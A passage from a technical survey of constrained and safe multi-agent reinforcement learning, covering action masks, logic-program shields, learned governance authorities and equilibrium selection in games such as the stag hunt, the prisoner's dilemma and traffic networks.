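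The first joint policy and all later ones must be feasible. With a single constraint, the agents can find a feasible first policy by ignoring their rewards and minimising the cost. If an agent's calculation lets it exceed the budget slightly, the procedure may get stuck at a policy that violates the constraint and is not an equilibrium.

Alatur and colleagues tested the method with two agents that cross a 4 by 4 grid in six steps. A collision costs 1, and the expected cost may not exceed 0.1. The agents started without collisions and ended up colliding once with probability 0.1, which is the limit. One solution of the dual problem for the same task has them collide in every run.

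These calculations assume that the agents know the transition probabilities. If they don't, they need samples. With a simulator that can be queried in any state, halving ε multiplies the proven bound on the number of samples by about 8. If the agents can only explore by acting, and have to stay within the budget while they do, halving ε multiplies the bound by about 32. Safe exploration also requires every agent to have a policy that stays strictly below the budget, whatever feasible policies the others use.

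Taking turns leads to an equilibrium, but not always a good one. In the capacity game, the first agent to move from (0, 0) takes the whole unit, and the procedure stops at (1, 0) with a total payoff of 0.5 instead of 0.75.

*Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2024) proves that, under a Slater-type assumption, agents can also reach an approximate equilibrium by learning independently. Its method penalises policies that move far from the current ones. The proof shows that the policies must barely change at some update, and that they are then close to an equilibrium.

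### Constraints in every state

When a constraint must hold at every moment instead of on average, it becomes a restriction on actions. *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* proves that the equilibria of games with such constraints correspond to those of a Markov game in which each state allows only certain actions. It then rounds the costs to compute equilibria that are approximately feasible.

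In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, Li and Azizan (2024) build this conversion into learning. Their agents share a reward, so at an equilibrium no agent can raise the team's return by changing only its own policy within the constraint. The theory assumes finitely many states and actions and known, deterministic transitions, although Li and Azizan describe an extension to random transitions.

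Each agent has two policies. The *safety policy* ignores the reward. Let h(x) be negative in states that violate the constraint. The safety value of a state x₀ is the smallest value of

γᵗ⁺¹ h(xₜ)

over all later steps t if everybody follows the safety policies, where γ is a discount factor below 1. It is at least 0 exactly when the agents stay safe for ever. They improve their safety policies one after another, and each picks the action that leads to the highest safety value given the others' latest choices. For four agents with five actions each, this takes 20 comparisons per state instead of the 625 needed to check every joint action.

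The states with a safety value of at least 0 form a safe region, which serves the same purpose as a shield's winning region but may be smaller. Suppose that in some state only the joint action (1, 1) prevents a crash and the agents currently play (0, 0). Neither agent can prevent the crash by changing its action alone, so the state may stay outside the safe region even though the agents could prevent the crash by both switching to 1.

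The *task policy* pursues the reward. Outside the safe region, it copies the safety policy. Inside the region, the agents again update one after another in random order. Each agent chooses the most rewarding action among those that keep the next state in the region, given what the others currently do.

This order prevents one agent's update from making another's action unsafe. An agent can always keep its current action on its turn. At first, the task policies are copies of the safety policies, which are safe together. Every switch keeps the task policies safe together, and the region can only grow, so they remain safe in later rounds. Li and Azizan prove that no agent ever runs out of allowed actions and that the procedure converges to a generalized Nash equilibrium.

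The order in which the agents move can still decide which equilibrium they reach. Suppose only (1, 1) is unsafe, and the team earns 2 from (1, 0), 1 from (0, 1) and nothing from (0, 0), where it starts. If agent 1 moves first, it switches to 1 and the team earns 2. If agent 2 moves first, it switches to 1. Agent 1 then cannot switch safely, and agent 2 would lower the reward by switching back, so the team stays at (0, 1) and earns 1.

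For larger problems, Li and Azizan developed MADAC, which uses neural networks to estimate the safety values. When actions are continuous, MADAC can't list the allowed ones, so each agent has a multiplier that penalises unsafe actions. Li and Azizan acknowledge that MADAC doesn't inherit the strict guarantees.

The tests of MADAC used three simulated robots whose joints were divided among two, three or four agents. The robots had to move forward as fast as possible without falling over, and two of them also had to stay below a speed limit. Across six tasks with five runs each, two unconstrained methods violated the constraints heavily. MADAC earned much more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian with no more violations, and on the four-legged robot it earned about as much as the better unconstrained method.

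The exact procedure would never leave a safe region once it had found one. The approximation gives up this guarantee, and the effect shows early in training. On the simplest robot, MADAC first learned to run too fast and only later to respect the speed limit, and during that time it violated the constraints more than MACPO did. The tests also provide little evidence about agents with separate interests, because all the agents in them control parts of one body and share its reward.

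## Restrictions among agents with different interests

When agents pursue separate rewards, removing an action from one agent can change which actions earn the others the most reward. A mask can therefore lead the group to a different outcome even where nothing dangerous can happen.

### A ban on one of two agents

In a *stag hunt*, two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. If both hunt the stag, they catch it and each gets 4. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0, and one who hunts a hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Both hunting the stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares.

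If the other hunter goes for the stag with probability q, the stag is worth 4q on average, so it is worth more than the hare only if q is above 3/4. If two learners start by choosing at random, the stag is worth 2 to each of them and the hare is worth 3, so both learn to hunt hares and earn 3.

If a mask forbids the hare to agent 1 alone, the stag becomes agent 2's best reply, because it yields 4 and the hare yields 3, and both agents then get 4. During the transition, while agent 2 still chooses at random, agent 1 averages 2 instead of the 3 that hares would yield. Once both agents choose the stag, the operator could in principle remove the mask, since agent 1 would get less by switching to hares. But agent 1 has learned nothing about the masked action, and if it then chose the hare more than a quarter of the time, agent 2 would do better by switching to hares.

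In a *prisoner's dilemma*, the same kind of ban hurts the agent it restricts. Two agents that cooperate get 3 each, and two that defect get 1 each. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. If only agent 1 is forbidden to defect, agent 2 still does best by defecting, because 5 is more than 3. Agent 1 then gets 0, down from 1 before the ban. The total still rises from 2 to 5, so an authority that looks only at the total would count the ban as a success. Forbidding both agents to defect gives each of them 3, but both masks have to stay, since either agent would gain 2 by defecting.

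*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) lists two standard measures that distinguish these cases. The *price of anarchy* divides the total payoff in an equilibrium, usually the worst one, by the best total a planner could reach. The *price of stability* does the same for the best equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the price of anarchy is 6/8 and the price of stability is 8/8. In the prisoner's dilemma, both are 2/6. A ban in the stag hunt therefore only has to select a good equilibrium already available to the agents, while the prisoner's dilemma has no good equilibrium to select.

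An outsider who cannot forbid actions can sometimes get the same result with a promise of payment. *K-Implementation* (2011) studies a trusted party that promises payments for certain outcomes. In the stag hunt, it could promise agent 1 a payment of 4 whenever agent 1 hunts the stag alone. Agent 1 then gets 4 from hunting the stag whatever agent 2 does, so agent 1 hunts it, agent 2 joins, and the outsider never has to pay. In the prisoner's dilemma, the outsider would have to pay each cooperator at least 2 in every round.

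Some language models respond to such devices more than others. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) added binding contracts, penalties, a mediator and other mechanisms to descriptions of games with two choices per player. The share of plays with the highest total payoff rose by 0.04 for the least responsive model and by 0.31 for the most responsive.

### Shields written as logic programs

Chatterji and Acar propose using shields to select equilibria. Each agent's shield is a program in ProbLog, a logic language in which facts can have probabilities. The program contains the probability the policy gives each action, facts about the current situation such as sensor readings, and rules that define when the next state is unsafe.

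Suppose a robot's policy steps right with probability 0.6 and stays with probability 0.4. A sensor puts the chance of another robot in the cell to the right at 0.5, and a rule makes stepping right unsafe if a robot is there. Stepping right is then safe with probability 0.5, and staying is always safe. The policy as a whole is safe with probability

P(safe | s) = Σ π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7.

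The reweighting described earlier then gives

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s),

which lowers the probability of stepping right to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The new policy is safe with probability 0.79.

If every action is either certainly safe or certainly unsafe, the formula gives an ordinary mask. Chatterji and Acar prove that each agent's shielded policy is at least as safe as its unshielded one in every state, as measured by that agent's own program. This guarantee is much weaker than that of a shield computed from a winning region, because it sets no minimum level of safety and covers only the next step.

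The policy-gradient version trains PPO on the shielded probabilities and adds a penalty of −α log P⁺(safe | s), where P⁺ is the safety of the shielded policy and α sets the weight. In the example, −log 0.79 is about 0.24. The Q-learning version adds the same penalty to the error that the network learns to reduce:

(r + γX − Q(s, a))² − α log P⁺(safe | s).

Here X is either the highest estimate in the next state or the estimate for the action the agent takes there.

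With perfect sensors, the shielded policy is always safe, the penalty is zero, and the method becomes ordinary Q-learning over the safe actions. Chatterji and Acar prove convergence for this case. Their proof assumes a Markov decision process, so it covers a single learner but not several that adapt to each other. In a preliminary test with one agent balancing a pole on a cart, the shield did not significantly change the safety of Q-learners, which was already high without it.

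### What the logic shields changed

The main experiments include three games for two agents:

- In the stag hunt, each agent gets 5 if both hunt the stag and 2 if both hunt hares.
- In the *centipede game*, a pot grows until one agent stops and takes slightly more than half. In theory, the first player should stop at once.
- The grid stag hunt puts two agents on a 5 by 5 grid with one stag and two plants. A joint hunt earns 10, a plant 2, and a failed solo hunt −2.

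The table shows average returns at the end of training over five runs, per round for the simple stag hunt and per episode for the others. Either both agents had a shield or neither did.

| Game and learning method | What the shield favours | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, PPO | Always the stag | 1.99 | 5.00 |
| Stag hunt, PPO | The stag 60% of the time | 1.99 | 2.57 |
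| Centipede, PPO | Always continuing | 42.35 | 100.50 |
| Centipede, Q-learning | Always continuing | 34.62 | 100.50 |
| Grid stag hunt, PPO | Attacking when both are next to the stag | 13.71 | 68.48 |
| Grid stag hunt, PPO | Approaching the stag, waiting, then attacking | 13.71 | 386.86 |

The shields that always favour one action leave the agents no other choice, so the returns of 5.00 and 100.50 follow from the rules of the games. The unshielded results are more informative about learning. In the centipede game, two agents that choose at random both continue with probability 1/4 at each stage. They reach the fifth stage in only one game out of 256, so they hardly ever see the large rewards.

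The second row involves a third equilibrium of the stag hunt, in which each agent hunts the stag 60% of the time and earns 2.6, about half of what each could earn. The shield sets the probability that hunting the stag is unsafe to the gap between 0.6 and the share of stags in the agent's last 50 actions, and the probability that hunting the hare is unsafe to the gap between 0.4 and the share of hares. Agents with this shield hunted the stag 58% of the time, but this result does not follow from the published formulas. The two gaps are always equal. For example, if an agent has hunted the stag 80% of the time, both are 0.2. Once the shield has 50 actions on record, it therefore rates both actions as equally safe, and its reweighting leaves the policy unchanged.

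In the grid, the weaker shield raised stags caught per episode from 0.09 to 12.80, but also raised failed solo hunts from 5.50 to 14.25. With the stronger shield, the agents caught 77.32 stags per episode. That shield's rules contain most of the winning strategy, so the gain largely reflects the value of a human-written plan.

Another test used a two-agent version of the common-pot game in which each agent has 2 coins and the multiplying factor varies from round to round. Chatterji and Acar describe their shield for this game as guiding agents to the expected equilibrium. The shield favours paying in whenever the average factor so far is at least 1. But at a factor of 1.5, an agent gets back only 0.75 for each coin it pays in, so it does better by keeping its coins whatever the other does. Yet each gets 3 if both pay and only 2 if neither does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and the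 cooperation the shield imposes is not an equilibrium.

The experiments with partly shielded groups of five fit the two simple cases. In the grid stag hunt, catches rose with the number of shielded agents, even when each agent had its own network. When more partners are willing to hunt the stag, the others are more likely to succeed by joining in, though part of the rise comes from the shielded agents themselves.

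In the pot game, shielding more agents lowered the average reward when the average factor was 0.5, because every coin in the pot lost half its value. A shared network again led the unshielded agents to put more coins into the pot, this time at their own expense, so it can spread harmful norms as well as useful ones.

### An authority that learns what to forbid

A learner can also work out the restrictions. Oesterle, Bartelt and colleagues, in *Self-Learning Governance of Black-Box Multi-Agent Systems* (2022), consider platforms such as stock exchanges, whose operator doesn't know the traders' goals or strategies but can refuse their orders. At every step, an authority observes the state s and each agent's observation oᵢ, and returns a set of allowed actions

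Aᵢ = π_G(s, oᵢ) ≠ ∅.

This has the form of a social law, except that the authority keeps revising it. Agents with the same observation get the same set. The authority's reward, between 0 and 1 per step, measures how well the system meets the operator's objective. The authority learns by PPO to maximise this reward and does not take the agents' own rewards into account.

Oesterle and colleagues measure the *degree of restriction* as the share of actions that the authority forbids, averaged over the agents. The authority incurs no penalty for forbidding actions, so it may leave each agent a single action if that serves the objective.

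In their test, agents sit in a circle and each repeatedly plays one of several cards. An agent sees only its own card and those of its two neighbours, and earns 1 when the three match. The authority sees all the cards but earns 1 only when everybody plays the same one. In a second setting, which Oesterle and colleagues call full control, the agents also earn a reward only when all the cards match. The table summarises ten runs of five million steps for each setting:

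| Agents | Cards | No authority | "Full control" | Authority, agents rewarded for local matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | Good but imperfect | Almost perfect | Almost perfect |
| 10 | 5 | Struggles | Good | Good |
| 15 | 7 | No full agreement | About half as successful as the last column | Best |
| 20 | 10 | No full agreement | No full agreement | Over 15–20% of steps in four of ten runs |

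Oesterle and colleagues conclude that combining restrictions with some freedom beats full control. Their comparison supports the narrower claim that an authority with a rare signal of success benefits from agents that have useful local goals. The runs differed in the agents' reward, and the authority in the "full control" runs could also allow several actions, as it did with 15 agents. The degree of restriction is also weak evidence that the authority learned to leave freedom, because with 20 agents it was around 50%, where an untrained authority starts.

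Operators may want to forbid no more than necessary. Oesterle and colleagues subtracted αρ from the authority's reward, where ρ is the degree of restriction and α a fixed weight. The authority then dropped nearly all its bans early on, because the penalty was the only signal it received until the first full agreement. Later it introduced more effective bans, but its reward was much lower, even before the penalty. Many runs never reached agreement, including some with few agents.

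The agents' goals in these tests were closely aligned with the authority's, because local matches lead towards a global one. Oesterle and colleagues leave conflicts between the two to future work.

### Improving the worst equilibrium

In his thesis, *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems*, Oesterle (2024) argues that an efficient method for learning the best restrictions is unlikely to exist in general, because the task amounts to reinforcement learning in a changing environment. The task is easier when the authority setting the restrictions knows the game.

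Oesterle and Sharon's *Socially Optimal Non-discriminatory Restrictions for Continuous-Action Games* (2023) looks for a ban on actions that applies equally to all agents and maximizes the total payoff in the worst equilibrium. If bans could differ between agents, the authority could dictate the outcome by leaving each agent only one action.

They prove that a ban which spares every action used in an equilibrium leaves that equilibrium in place, because an agent with no better option before the ban has none among fewer options. To improve the worst equilibrium, a ban must therefore remove at least one action used in it. Their algorithm finds the worst equilibrium, removes a small range around one of its actions, and repeats this on the resulting action sets. It assumes that every restricted game has an equilibrium in which agents don't randomise.

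The existence of equilibria is less of a problem when agents may randomise. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2011) proves that equilibria exist in some types of Markov game if each agent's remaining policies form a convex set. Action masks meet this condition, because a mixture of two policies that avoid an action also avoids it.

A ban can make matters worse, as a game in Oesterle, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *RAISE the Bar*, illustrates. Each cell gives the payoffs of agent 1 and agent 2:

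| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1: b** | 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 6 |
| **Agent 1: c** | 0, 0 | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the authority forbids c, the agents lose the equilibrium (c, c), which is worth 8 in total, and can at best settle on (b, b), worth 4. Oesterle and colleagues present (c, c) as the only equilibrium and conclude that no ban helps. They overlook that (a, a) is also an equilibrium, since an agent that switches alone gets 0 instead of 1. Forbidding a removes this equilibrium and raises the total in the worst equilibrium from 2 to 8.

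Their main application is traffic, where a shortcut that attracts every driver can slow everybody down, an effect known as *Braess' paradox*. In one small network, closing the shortcut cuts the travel time from 17 to 15. In a larger network that combines two such structures, the best closure depends on where people are going. The table gives travel times when all drivers make the same trip:

| Trip | All roads open | Shortcut closed | Shortcut and a second road closed |
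|---|---|---|---|
| First trip | 17 | 15 | 18 |
| Second trip | 25 | 26 | 24 |

A fixed law cannot be best for both, so the authority has to watch the traffic and adapt.

Oesterle and colleagues also compared closures with tolls that rise with congestion. Both cut average travel time by about 3% on a random network with 59 junctions. Under tolls, drivers who cared more about money had longer trips, while closures treated all drivers alike. The team had searched for a network in which closing one road helps, so the test doesn't show how often closures would work on other networks.

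### Whose objective, and how agents respond

Which outcome counts as best depends on whose payoffs the authority adds up. In one of Oesterle and Sharon's examples, two firms choose how much to produce. The price is 120 minus their total output, and each unit costs 12 to make. In equilibrium, each firm produces 36 units and earns 1,296. A cap of 27 units per firm raises each firm's profit to 1,458. Oesterle and Sharon count this as a gain in social utility because they add up only the firms' profits.

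However, the authority has in effect organised a cartel, and the buyers now pay 66 per unit instead of 48 and get 54 units instead of 72. Economists usually measure buyers' benefit as the difference between what they were willing to pay and the price. By that measure, the buyers lose 1,134, while the firms together gain 324.

A total also doesn't show how the payoffs are distributed. *RAISE the Bar* compares a hundred cars that each wait five seconds at a junction with one car that waits 500 seconds while the rest drive on, and the total wait is the same in both cases. Authorities may also have aims of their own, such as less noise or more toll revenue.

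Agents that can leave will not accept every objective. In *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026) design balanced payments that raise total welfare and make taking part worthwhile for every agent. The one-sided ban in the prisoner's dilemma would not be worthwhile for the restricted agent, which would lose its payoff of 1.

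Agents that stay may look for ways around a ban. Suppose one of the two firms splits into two subsidiaries, each with its own cap of 27. Together they can produce 40.5 units, the best reply to the other firm's 27, and earn about 1,640 instead of 1,458. The other firm's profit falls to about 1,094. Even when a rule treats all agents alike, the authority must know which agents have the same owner.

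Oesterle and colleagues (2022) give the possibility of such exploitation as a reason to change restrictions while the system runs. But if restrictions respond to behaviour, agents have a reason to change their behaviour to influence the restrictions. In the traffic example, a company whose cars make the second trip could send out empty cars to make that trip look more popular. If the authority then closed both roads, drivers on the first trip would need 18 units of time instead of 15. Pernpeintner warns in *Toward a Self-Learning Governance Loop for Competitive Multi-Attribute MAS* that agents' actions may reflect strategy and not their real preferences, and that agents can manipulate an authority that assumes otherwise. Pernpeintner proposes using only observed actions and their results, without inferring what agents want. This would not expose the empty cars, because the trips really take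 place.

The authority and the agents also make each other's learning problem harder. The authority's environment is stationary only if the agents' policies stay fixed, and every revision of the rules changes the game for the agents. The software in *DRAMA at the PettingZoo* therefore treats the component that sets the restrictions as an additional player. Oesterle and colleagues expect an authority to do better when agents change slowly, as certified self-driving cars might, but in their card game the agents kept learning and results varied a lot from run to run.
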